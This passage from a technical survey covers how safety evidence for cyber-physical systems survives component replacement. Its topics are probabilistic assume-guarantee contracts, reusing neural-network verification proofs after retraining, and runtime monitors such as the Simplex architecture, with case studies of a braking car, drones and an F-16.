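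Often a team can prove that a component works in some situations but can only test it in the others. Vin and colleagues introduce an operation for this, the weak merge. From the contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), it forms a contract that assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. Suppose the first contract holds with probability p₁ when A₁ is true, and the second with probability p₂ when A₁ is false. The merged contract then holds with a probability of at least

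p₁·P(A₁) + p₂·(1 − P(A₁))

The tool implements the case where the user has proved the first contract, so p₁ is 1. It draws random situations, counts those that meet A₁ as successes without simulating them, and simulates the rest. This saves time only if the tool can determine at the start of a run whether the situation meets A₁, as it can with the weather. The two contracts' guarantees should normally be the same, because the merged contract guarantees only that one of them holds.

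### A braking car and a drone

In the first of two case studies, a car drives behind another at up to 5.4 m/s and must stay more than 5 m away. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance, and the perception component outputs the median. Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. They assumed nothing about the camera. The median of three numbers lies within the range of any two of them, so it is accurate to within 0.1 m whenever both the radar and the laser are.

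The researchers proved that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of 99%. These conditions covered 35% of the situations, which left 65% to test.

The second case study is a drone that has to approach a wall and the floor without coming within 1 m of either. It estimates its position with satellite navigation and a visual system. The researchers assumed that satellite navigation is accurate to within 0.3 m when reception is good, and that the visual system is equally accurate when the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also assumed that the drone follows its commands closely in moderate wind. All these conditions held in 53% of the situations.

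After eight hours of simulation, the guaranteed probabilities were as follows:

| System | Without the sensor guarantees | With the sensor guarantees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The drone never failed in either analysis, which ran 1,752 simulations without the sensor guarantees and 1,738 with them. Its bound improved because all 1,738 came from the 47% of situations that the proof did not cover. The bound for series without failures limits the failure rate in those situations to about 0.40%. Since the drone can fail only there, its overall failure rate is at most about 0.19%.

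The result for the car is harder to interpret. Vin and colleagues describe the lower figure, 91.55%, as the result of monolithic testing, but the tests behind it checked only the perception contract. Every distance error above 0.1 m therefore counts as a failure, even if the car stays far enough away. The figure combines a bound of 92.55% from these tests with the assumed 99% for the brakes. A direct test of the car's distance, like the one for the drone, might have given a higher figure.

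The car's run counts are also inconsistent. In the analysis without sensor guarantees, perception broke its contract on 220 of the 3,594 runs that counted. In the other analysis, which drew all its runs from the 65% of situations outside the guarantees, it did so on 197 of 3,643. If the radar and laser kept their guarantees, all 220 failures must also have come from those situations, but at the second analysis's failure rate, there should have been only about 126. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The simulated sensors may have broken their assumed guarantees, or the two analyses may have used different mixes of situations. About 2.5 points of the method's 3-percentage-point gain come from this difference in failure rates, and only about 0.5 from the narrower statistical margin. The drone results are therefore better evidence for the method.

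All of these probabilities apply to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Neither study ran a real neural network. The car's camera, for example, was a formula that added a small random error to the true distance. The proofs may become quick to write. The researchers spent a long time writing the car's Lean proofs by hand, while the programming agent Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes, and Lean checked both sets.

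### Does a test result survive a replacement?

Vin and colleagues argue that after a change to a system, only the changed components need new tests or proofs. Their definitions support this for proofs, because a proof covers every trace and so remains valid even if the traces' probabilities change.

A test result, by contrast, is a bound for one distribution of traces. As defined, this distribution depends on both the surroundings and the complete system, because the surroundings react to what the system does. The rule for composing two contracts requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution. Replacing the controller can leave the operating distribution unchanged, but the car behaves differently in the same situations and produces different traces. The camera's old test result is therefore no longer a bound for the new car. This is an inference from the definitions, and neither case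 study tests it by replacing a component.

Suppose the braking car's camera never breaks its contract when the car brakes gently, but breaks it on 20% of runs with hard braking because the nose dips. The old controller brakes hard on 5% of runs, so the camera satisfies its contract with a probability of 99%. A new controller satisfies the old controller's contract on every trace but brakes hard on 50% of runs. The probability that the camera satisfies its contract falls to 90%, although the camera is unchanged and the new controller is a valid replacement.

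The effect might be small in the braking case study, because the largest sensor errors depend on the weather and the width of the car in front, which are both fixed before the run starts. Still, a controller that stays behind the other car for longer creates more chances for sensor errors. The drone's tested contract describes the drone as a whole, so replacing any component would mean repeating all the simulations.

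The same problem arises for robots that move among people or other robots. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls it an "endogenous distribution shift". When a robot gets a new controller, the people and robots around it react differently, so data recorded with the old controller no longer represent what happens. This undermines conformal prediction, which calculates an error limit from recorded errors. The next error stays within that limit with a chosen probability, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. According to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), every controller update violates this condition. The paper therefore enlarges the robot's safety margin to cover the effect of the update. This requires a limit on how much the errors can change from one controller to the next, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF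 Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) assumes such a limit.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two alternatives. Engineers can reweight the old data according to how likely each trace is under the new controller, or they can repeat the calibration until the distribution settles. The second approach gives a guarantee for the settled distribution, but not after each intermediate update.

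### Restrictions that make test results reusable

A limit on the shift can also keep an old test result for a contract usable. If no trace is more than r times as likely with the new controller as with the old one, the camera's failure probability grows by at most a factor of r. In the example, runs with hard braking become ten times as likely, so the camera's failure probability is at most 10 × 1% = 10%, and it does reach 10%. The team doesn't have to test the camera again, but it must justify the factor of ten, which may require new simulations of the car.

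Another option is to write the distribution into the contract. Zheng and colleagues include distribution shift among the conditions a learned component's assumption may cover. If the camera's contract assumed hard braking on at most 5% of runs, the new controller would fail the check of that assumption. But no single trace can violate such an assumption, so it doesn't fit into an ordinary contract.

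*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) allows randomness only in inputs that no component controls, such as electrical noise in a sensor, and the contract specifies their distribution. A component satisfies the contract with level β if there is a probability of at least β that the random inputs take values for which the component keeps its guarantee, whatever the values of its other inputs. A customer could give a supplier the distribution and ask for a component with a level of 90%.

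In this theory, two contracts cannot be composed if one treats a signal produced by the other component as random. If they can be composed, components with levels β₁ and β₂ form a system with a level of at least β₁β₂. The levels multiply because the theory assumes that the random inputs of different components are independent. A contract that refines another must keep the same distribution for the random inputs they share.

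These restrictions make a component's level independent of its neighbours, but they can make it much lower. If random noise decides which hard-braking runs the camera fails on, the camera's level is 80%, because the theory assumes that the car may always brake hard. Unlike the 99%, which was valid only with the old controller, the 80% remains valid with any controller.

### Probabilities inside the contract

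In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) put the probability inside the assumption or the guarantee. A guarantee might be "at every reading, the error is at most 2 m with a probability of at least 0.99". A component either satisfies this contract or does not, so the usual definitions of composition and refinement still apply.

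For linear systems with random disturbances, the refinement check can be written as an optimization problem. Exact formulas for the probabilities are rarely available, so the check uses conservative approximations, which may fail to confirm a valid refinement but do not confirm an invalid one. The check applies to a given model of the control loop and its noise, so a replacement that changes the model would require a new check.

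The probability in such a guarantee applies to each moment separately. If each of 100 readings has a 1% chance of being wrong, the union bound on the chance of at least one error is 100%, so it gives no guarantee for a run that needs all 100 to be right. The system proof for the braking car would therefore need a much lower limit on the error probability of each reading, or evidence about how the errors depend on each other.

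*High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) describes how networks of these contracts can represent the safety argument for a whole system. A separate probabilistic model, a Bayesian network, then estimates how much confidence is justified in that argument.

### Teams of trained agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies contracts to agents that learn by trial and error. In its main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze and have to press plates in the right order to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each step of the task has a contract with a time limit, a minimum probability of success and a rule for choosing the next step. An agent's trained behaviour, called its policy, has to meet all three.

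A step's probability of success is the worst case over all the situations in which the step can begin, so it doesn't matter how the previous agent left the maze, as long as that agent completed its step. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent. If each of three steps succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every possible starting situation, all three succeed in sequence with probability at least 0.99³, or about 0.970.

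A replacement also has to choose the next step with exactly the probabilities in the contract. Suppose the team can take an upper path, which succeeds with probability 0.99, or a lower path, which succeeds with probability 0.80. If it takes the upper path 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.971. A new agent that performs its own step perfectly but chooses each path half the time would reduce this to 0.895. The rule is stricter than safety requires, because it also excludes an agent that always chooses the upper path.

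With these requirements, Klukas and Neary show that agents which satisfy their separate contracts also satisfy the combined contract. They assume that the team works on one step at a time and that waiting agents do not interfere. The second assumption would be strong for cars in traffic, where a waiting car can block the road.

In the maze, the training program reassigned two steps to the knight after the original pieces had an estimated success probability of zero on them. The estimates then rose to about 0.99 or higher. This shows that one agent can take over another's step, but it does not test replacement under a fixed contract, because the program adjusted the required probabilities during training. On three other tasks, every team succeeded in all its final evaluations.

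The evidence for each agent's contract is weaker than the theory requires. The program estimated each success probability from 128 episodes with randomly chosen starting situations, and Klukas and Neary warn that such estimates are not certified worst-case probabilities. Even 128 successes would be consistent with an average failure rate as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and the tests could miss a starting situation from which the agent always fails. When the program reused a policy for the same kind of step at another point in the task, it trained and tested the policy again.

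## How much of a neural network's proof survives retraining?

After retraining the braking car's camera network, a team has to check it against its contract again, which can take a long time. Retraining usually changes weights in many layers, whereas edits to an ordinary program tend to affect only a small part of it. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue that developers still judge networks mainly by their accuracy on test data because verifiers have to start from scratch after every change. Several methods now reuse parts of the old proof, and they work well when the weights have barely changed, but only on networks much smaller than those in use.

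### What a neural-network verifier proves

Given a network f, a set of inputs D and a set of safe outputs S, a verifier tries to prove that f(x) lies in S for every x in D. This property has the form of a contract with assumption D and guarantee S. D usually contains infinitely many inputs, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1%.

Most of the networks in this research consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between −1 and 1:

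n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

Suppose the output y must never exceed 12. The simplest kind of proof passes interval bounds from layer to layer. x₁ − 2x₂ is at most 1 + 2 = 3, so n₁ lies between 0 and 3. n₂ also lies between 0 and 3, and n₃ lies between 0 and 2. Therefore y is at most 2·3 + 2·3 − 0 = 12, which proves the property.

This bound is loose because y never exceeds 6. The value of n₁ reaches 3 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and n₂ reaches 3 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. These two cases cannot occur together, but the intervals do not capture that.

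The table shows the upper bounds if retraining changes one weight, either the weight of n₁ in the output from 2 to 1.9 or the weight of x₂ in n₁ from −2 to −2.1.

| | Old network | Output weight 1.9 | First-layer weight −2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on n₁ | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Bound on n₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bound on n₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bound on y | 12 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| True maximum of y | 6 | 6 | 6 |

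The new output weight leaves the first layer unchanged, so the team only has to recompute the last bound. The new first-layer weight invalidates the old bound on n₁, so the interval proof fails even though the network is as safe as before.

A verifier can often settle such a case by splitting it. If x₁ − 2.1x₂ is negative, n₁ is 0 and y is at most 6. Otherwise x₂ is at most x₁/2.1, and so at most 0.48. Then n₂ is at most 2.48, and y is at most 2·3.1 + 2·2.48, or about 11.2. Both bounds are below 12, so the property holds.

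This search is called branch and bound. Each split separates the inputs that switch a neuron on from those that leave it at zero, and the verifier keeps splitting until the bounds prove every case safe or it finds an unsafe input. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer for ReLU networks. But splitting k neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so the running time depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits first.

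### Checking the old bounds

Cheng and Yan store each layer's bounds from the old proof. The property still holds after retraining if each new layer maps all inputs within its old input bounds to outputs within its old output bounds. This is the argument for a row of components, with layers as the components. The checks don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

If a layer fails its check, the team can check several layers together with a more exact method. In the small example, this means skipping the bound on n₁ and computing the true maximum of y directly. The team can also widen the broken bound and recompute the later ones. Once a recomputed bound fits inside the old one, the rest of the old proof still applies. If neither method works, the property may still be true, but the team has to verify much or all of the new network again.

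Cheng and Yan also consider a larger set of inputs, which a team may need because the car has met situations the old proof did not cover. One method uses a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, and the output changes by at most 100 times as much as the input. Each new output is then within 2 of an old one, so it lies between −1 and 10.

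They tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale car whose network looks at a camera image and chooses the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network in four steps and checked it after each. The checks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation was smaller. When the weights stayed the same and only the set of inputs grew, the checks took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time.

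In their experiment, Cheng and Yan froze the convolutional layers, which process the image, and verified only the layers after them. The proof therefore covers only outputs of the frozen layers that fall within the ranges recorded on the race track, plus a buffer. Cheng and Yan do not report how much retraining changed the weights.

### Reusing the search

IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses the splits from an earlier branch-and-bound search. In the small example, the verifier divided the inputs according to whether n₁ was on or off. The same division covers every input of the retrained network, because n₁ is still either on or off whatever the weights. IVAN can therefore start from the final cases of the old search and skip the earlier stages, where the bounds were too loose. If a case no longer passes, IVAN splits it further. A poor choice of splits can slow the verification but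 cannot make the result wrong.

IVAN also removes splits that did little to tighten the old bounds. In one worked example, a search from scratch computes bounds nine times. Starting from the old final cases reduces this to five, and removing an unhelpful split reduces it to three.

Ugare and colleagues calculate how much change the old search can tolerate when only the last layer changes. Suppose the network has one output, the old proof showed it to be safe by a margin m, and the vector entering the last layer has length at most η. The old search's final cases are still enough if the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is at most m/η.

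Most of the tests used quantization, which rounds the weights so that the network runs faster on a small computer. On five networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs, with 512 to 9,508 neurons, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as verification from scratch after rounding to 16 bits, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast after coarser rounding to 8 bits. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, it was 9.5 times as fast with 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast with 8.

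They also changed every weight at random, by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed relative to verification from scratch, so a number below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
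| Photographs, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2% change alters a network more than quantization or fine-tuning usually does. The results are therefore encouraging for light fine-tuning, although the experiments did not test it. They are less encouraging for a camera network retrained extensively on winter images, because at the 10% change, four of the five networks took longer to verify with proof reuse than without it.

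*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, by Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, saves a different part of the search. It records conflicts, which identify regions of the search that no input can reach, and reuses them for related questions about the same network. Unlike a list of splits, a conflict depends on the weights, so after retraining a verifier would have to confirm each conflict before relying on it.

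### The limits of proof sharing

Another way to reuse a proof is to store a template, which is a set of values at a middle layer that the remaining layers are known to turn into safe outputs. If the bounds for a new question fall inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer. Fischer and colleagues introduced templates in 2022 to reuse proofs across different questions about one network, and cut the computation needed for verification by a factor of up to 2.9. In the same year, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic adapted templates to transfer proofs between a network and approximate versions of it, such as quantized ones.

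*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) explains when templates help in terms of the neurons that the bounds leave undecided between on and off. A template that covers many questions must leave a neuron undecided if any of those questions does. If the undecided neurons vary widely from question to question, the template becomes too loose for the verifier to prove anything from it. Adding templates does not solve the problem, because building them and comparing each question with them also takes time.

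To measure this, the researchers calculated the share of a layer's neurons that were settled in at least a given fraction of the questions about an image. They used 12 seven-layer networks with 200 neurons per layer, and changed a few pixels, a small patch, or the rotation, contrast and brightness of the image. Templates generally matched more often where more neurons were settled. Matches were rare in the first layer, where they would have saved the most work, and more common in later layers. They were also more common in networks trained for provable robustness.

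They then timed 750,000 questions per network on networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. Templates at fixed layers helped most on a digit network, where 87% of the questions matched and verification was 1.91 times as fast. On an ordinarily trained photograph network, none matched, and the templates slowed verification by about 10%. The worst slowdown was 14%. Their program, FastCert, first tries 200 sample questions and doesn't use templates if they seem unlikely to save time. This reduced the average slowdown in unsuitable cases from 10.1% to 1.6%. Overall, FastCert averaged 1.13 times the speed of the fixed strategy.

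These results make it less likely that a small library of stored proofs will speed up the verification of any network. They do not show how well templates survive retraining, because the experiments changed the questions but kept the weights fixed. Light fine-tuning may change the bounds for a single question much less than switching to a different question does. But the same difficulty would arise if retraining changed which neurons the bounds leave undecided.

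### Retraining within the old proof

In the methods so far, a team retrains the network first and then finds out how much of the proof is left. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, instead make the old proof a constraint on training. They attach a certificate to the network for each property it has been shown to satisfy. The certificate gives a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, and the retraining uses it in three ways:

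1. Before training, the program draws a few inputs from the region that the certificate covers, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new data.
2. During training, a penalty discourages changes that would take neurons outside their bounds.
3. After each round of training, the program checks the certificates. If one is broken, it loosens the bounds where the proof allows this, or adjusts the weights until the proof holds again.

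In one example, the researchers took a network that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart, with certificates of robustness in the region around each of 25 images, and retrained it to recognize 2 and 3 as well. They added ten neurons to each hidden layer and let the new neurons take input from the old ones but not the reverse, so that the new features could not disturb the old ones.

The method preserved all the verified properties on collision-avoidance, digit, photograph and census data, while existing retraining methods often lost some. Pham and Sun report that the retrained networks "often maintain high utility", so keeping the certificates can reduce accuracy. That loss may still be acceptable if keeping them avoids a new system proof. The method can preserve only properties that someone has already verified.

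### Contracts between the parts of one network

A neural network can be too large to verify even once, because the verifier runs out of memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a program called CoVeNN, which cuts a network into consecutive parts and verifies them one at a time. Each part's guarantee is a set of bounds on its outputs, which becomes the next part's assumption.

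It is hard to find bounds that are wide enough to hold for the first part and narrow enough to prove the property on the second. In CoVeNN's example, two signals connect the parts. A quick calculation shows that the first signal stays between −5 and 5 and the second between −10 and 10, but these ranges are too wide to prove the property. In sample runs, the signals stay within −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, which may be too narrow to hold for every input. CoVeNN tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, and cannot prove them. The attempt does prove limits of −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, which are narrow enough to prove the property on the second part.

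Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 problems from seven networks with 10,000 to 706,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest network had 110 layers. Existing verifiers solved at most 14 of the problems and often ran out of memory. CoVeNN solved 45 with its first, coarse bounds and 95 after refining them. In a separate test on networks built from repeated blocks of layers, two leading verifiers ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card once a network had more than nine blocks, while CoVeNN could handle 36.

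CoVeNN was not designed for retraining, and these tests did not include any. But its intermediate bounds could serve the same purpose as those that Cheng and Yan store. If a team retrained only the last part of a network, the guarantees of the earlier parts would still hold.

### How large are the networks?

Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered their verifiers on 25 sets of benchmark problems. Duong and colleagues note that the maximum network depth in the competition had increased over the years from 6 layers to 21.

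CoVeNN's largest test network is much deeper than that, but it has only 706,000 parameters, which is small for a practical system. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015 that many perception systems have built on, has about 25 million, or 36 times as many. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 250,000 times as many. The difficulty of verification also depends on the property, the set of inputs and how the network was trained. None of these experiments comes close to showing that a team could verify a language model once, let alone again after each update.

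### Small image changes and perception contracts

Even a network that a verifier can handle may lack a proof of the property its contract requires. For image networks, most of these experiments prove local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a particular image alters the network's answer. The braking car's perception contract instead requires the estimated distance to be within 2 m of the true distance.

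A robust estimate can be wrong. Suppose an image shows an obstacle 40 m away and the network estimates 45 m. A verifier might prove that the estimate stays between 44.9 m and 45.1 m for every small change to the pixels. The proof would be correct, but the network would violate its contract on every one of those images.

The proof has some value for the contract if the original estimate is good. Suppose the obstacle is 40 m away, the network estimates 41.5 m, and the verifier proves that small pixel changes shift the estimate by at most 0.3 m. The error is then at most 1.8 m on all the altered images, as long as they still depict an obstacle 40 m away. The proof extends one test result to infinitely many images, but they all look almost the same as the original.

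The contract also covers small changes in the world that cause large changes in the image. If the obstacle is a metre closer, its edges move and some pixels change from the colour of the road to the colour of the obstacle. Glare or a wet lens can alter most of the image. Das and colleagues tested geometric changes, such as rotating a digit by up to 2° and changing its contrast by up to 10%. These are closer to what a camera might record, but they still alter an existing image. Proving the perception contract would require a model of how every permitted state of the world produces an image.

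Networks with a few physical inputs avoid this problem. Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft, and one standard property requires that it never output "no conflict" for a certain range of those numbers. Such a property can serve directly as a contract, and a team could use the old bounds or splits to prove it again after retraining. For a retrained camera network, the same methods can renew a robustness proof, but the team still has to measure the new network's errors on images with known true distances.

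## Can a runtime monitor enforce a contract on a component that cannot be verified?

If nobody can prove that a controller meets its contract, a team can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the controller as it runs and intervenes when the contract is about to be violated. The team can then replace the controller without proving anything about the new one, provided that the monitor receives accurate information about the machine and its surroundings.

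The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, describe it as a way to introduce new control software while a system keeps running. They demonstrated it on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Simplex has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified
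- a simple verified controller, which may be slow but provably keeps the machine safe
- a verified switch, which decides at regular intervals which of the two is in charge.

The team treats all three as a single component with one contract. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used Simplex for remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system follows the same pattern, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

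### When the switch has to act

The switch must act while the verified controller can still prevent an accident. A state is recoverable if the verified controller, taking over in that state, keeps the system safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that this definition takes inertia into account. A fast car 5 m from a wall has not crashed yet, but its state is no longer recoverable.

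Let R be the set of recoverable states, and let Next(s) contain every state that the system could pass through from s up to the next check, whatever the untrusted controller commands. The untrusted controller may stay in charge only if

Next(s) ⊆ R

Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 10 m/s. The verified controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the switch checks the state every 0.1 s. Braking takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m, but the switch must leave more room than that because the untrusted controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before the next check. In that 0.1 s, the vehicle would cover 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs another 10.4 m to stop. The switch therefore has to act if the wall is less than about 11.4 m away.

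For a distance d, speed v, braking rate b, maximum acceleration a and check interval Δ, the untrusted controller may stay in charge if

d ≥ vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/2b

With a check only every 0.5 s, the switch would have to act at 17.4 m.

### Why a new controller needs no proof

The safety proof is an induction over the checks:

1. The system starts in R.
2. Suppose the state is in R at some check. If the switch leaves the untrusted controller in charge, the switching condition keeps the state in R until the next check.
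3. If the switch puts the verified controller in charge, the state stays in R by the definition of a recoverable state.
4. The state is therefore in R at the next check too, and so at all times. Every state in R is safe.

Only step 2 involves the untrusted controller, and it already allows for every command that the machine can carry out. Let S(U) be the set of traces of the whole package with the untrusted controller U. With the package's assumption A and guarantee G, the proof shows that

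S(U) ∩ A ⊆ G for every U

This is a stronger result than the earlier one about replacement, which required a team to check each new component against the old contract.

The assumption A still has to hold. It includes a correct starting state, checks that run on time and an accurate model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine moves and so invalidate the original design. If worn brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a switch that acts at 11.4 m is too late.

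The guarantee covers safety but not progress. If a new controller always steers towards the wall, the vehicle will keep stopping in front of it and never reach its destination. A system contract that guarantees arrival within 90 seconds therefore needs new evidence after each replacement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar gap in simulated driving with randomly injected faults. Safety monitoring alone did not keep the vehicle on its mission when the high-level commands were wrong, so the framework also checks whether each command is admissible for the mission.

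### What a monitor costs on a drone

The switch also needs a rule for when to return control to the unverified controller. If it switches back too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the verified controller to remain active for a minimum time.

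*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, instead uses a second set of states, from which no possible command could take the robot out of the safe set within two check intervals. It returns control to the unverified controller only when the robot is in this second set. The switch also intervenes if the robot could leave the safe set within two intervals, because the verified controller runs periodically and must run at least once before the robot leaves. For the vehicle approaching the wall, checking two intervals ahead would raise the switching distance from 11.4 m to 12.9 m.

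Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone that had to fly between four points. The trip took 10 s with the untrusted controller alone, 24 s with the verified controller alone and 14 s with the monitored combination. On its own, the untrusted controller sometimes hit obstacles.

They then simulated 104 hours of flight, or about 1,500 km. The untrusted components had control more than 96% of the time, and verified ones took control 109 times to avert a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case the switch had correctly selected the verified controller, but the computer did not run it in time. These delays broke the proof's timing assumption, and Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes. *S3A* describes another remedy, System-Level Simplex, which runs the verified controller and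 the switch on their own hardware so that the untrusted controller cannot use up their processor time.

The drone had three monitored modules, which planned routes, followed them and managed the battery. The battery module lands the drone if two more intervals of the heaviest possible use could leave too little charge to land from its maximum height. Each module's proof assumes nothing about what the other modules do. Desai and colleagues show that all three guarantees hold together, provided that no two modules control the same output.

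Modules that depend on each other are harder to combine. If one switches to its verified controller, a neighbour may have to switch too, and Desai and colleagues leave this coordination to future work. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses part of the problem by deriving each component's switching rule from the assumptions in its contract. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues ran several monitored modules on a simulated team of surveillance robots.

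### Shields for discrete decisions

Some rules concern discrete choices, for which no ready-made backup controller exists. For these rules, a program can compute a monitor called a shield from a requirement in temporal logic and a finite model of the surroundings. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015. The computation treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings make the worst possible moves. It finds every state from which the component can always meet the requirement, and the shield blocks any choice that would lead outside this set.

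Suppose a warehouse robot moves one cell per step through an aisle five cells long. A warning light can come on at any time, and the aisle must be empty two steps later. The robot can get out in time from the second cell, but it needs three steps from the middle cell, so the shield never lets it enter the middle cell. This restriction keeps the aisle safe with any route planner, but it also means that no planner can get the robot across. With three steps of warning, the shield would allow the crossing.

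The program has to examine the states of the whole model, so state explosion limits shields as well. Shields suit small sets of rules, such as traffic rules or limits on a software agent's tool calls, better than detailed physical motion.

### Replacing the backup controller

Simplex lets a team replace the untrusted controller freely, but a new backup controller needs a new proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace this proof with runtime checks in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Their monitor verifies a sequence of planned commands before the machine may rely on it. If no new sequence passes in time, the machine follows a stored sequence that has already passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

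*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between less computation during operation and fewer unnecessarily early switches. Conditions that engineers calculate in advance take little computation to check, but they can make the switch act earlier than necessary. Computing the reachable states during operation can avoid some of these early switches, but it may take too long on a small onboard computer. Engineers also have to design the switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

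### Flight tests on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024. A human pilot played the role of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

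Here h is the safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and β sets how sharply the program reacts. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the influence at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and all of it at zero. The pilot has no influence at the edge of the recoverable set, so the modelled aircraft cannot leave the set.

In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because Guardrails limited only the commanded force and the real actuators were more complicated than the model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor.

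A hostile pilot is a good test of a monitor that is supposed to work with any controller, but 14 tests provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if they had been a random sample with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 19%. The proof covers many more situations, but only for a simplified aircraft without wind.

### If the monitor cannot see the obstacle

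The jet's flight systems supplied its altitude and position. A car's monitor also needs to know where the obstacles are, and that information may come from the same network that nobody could verify. This dependence is the main objection to relying on runtime monitors for autonomous vehicles.

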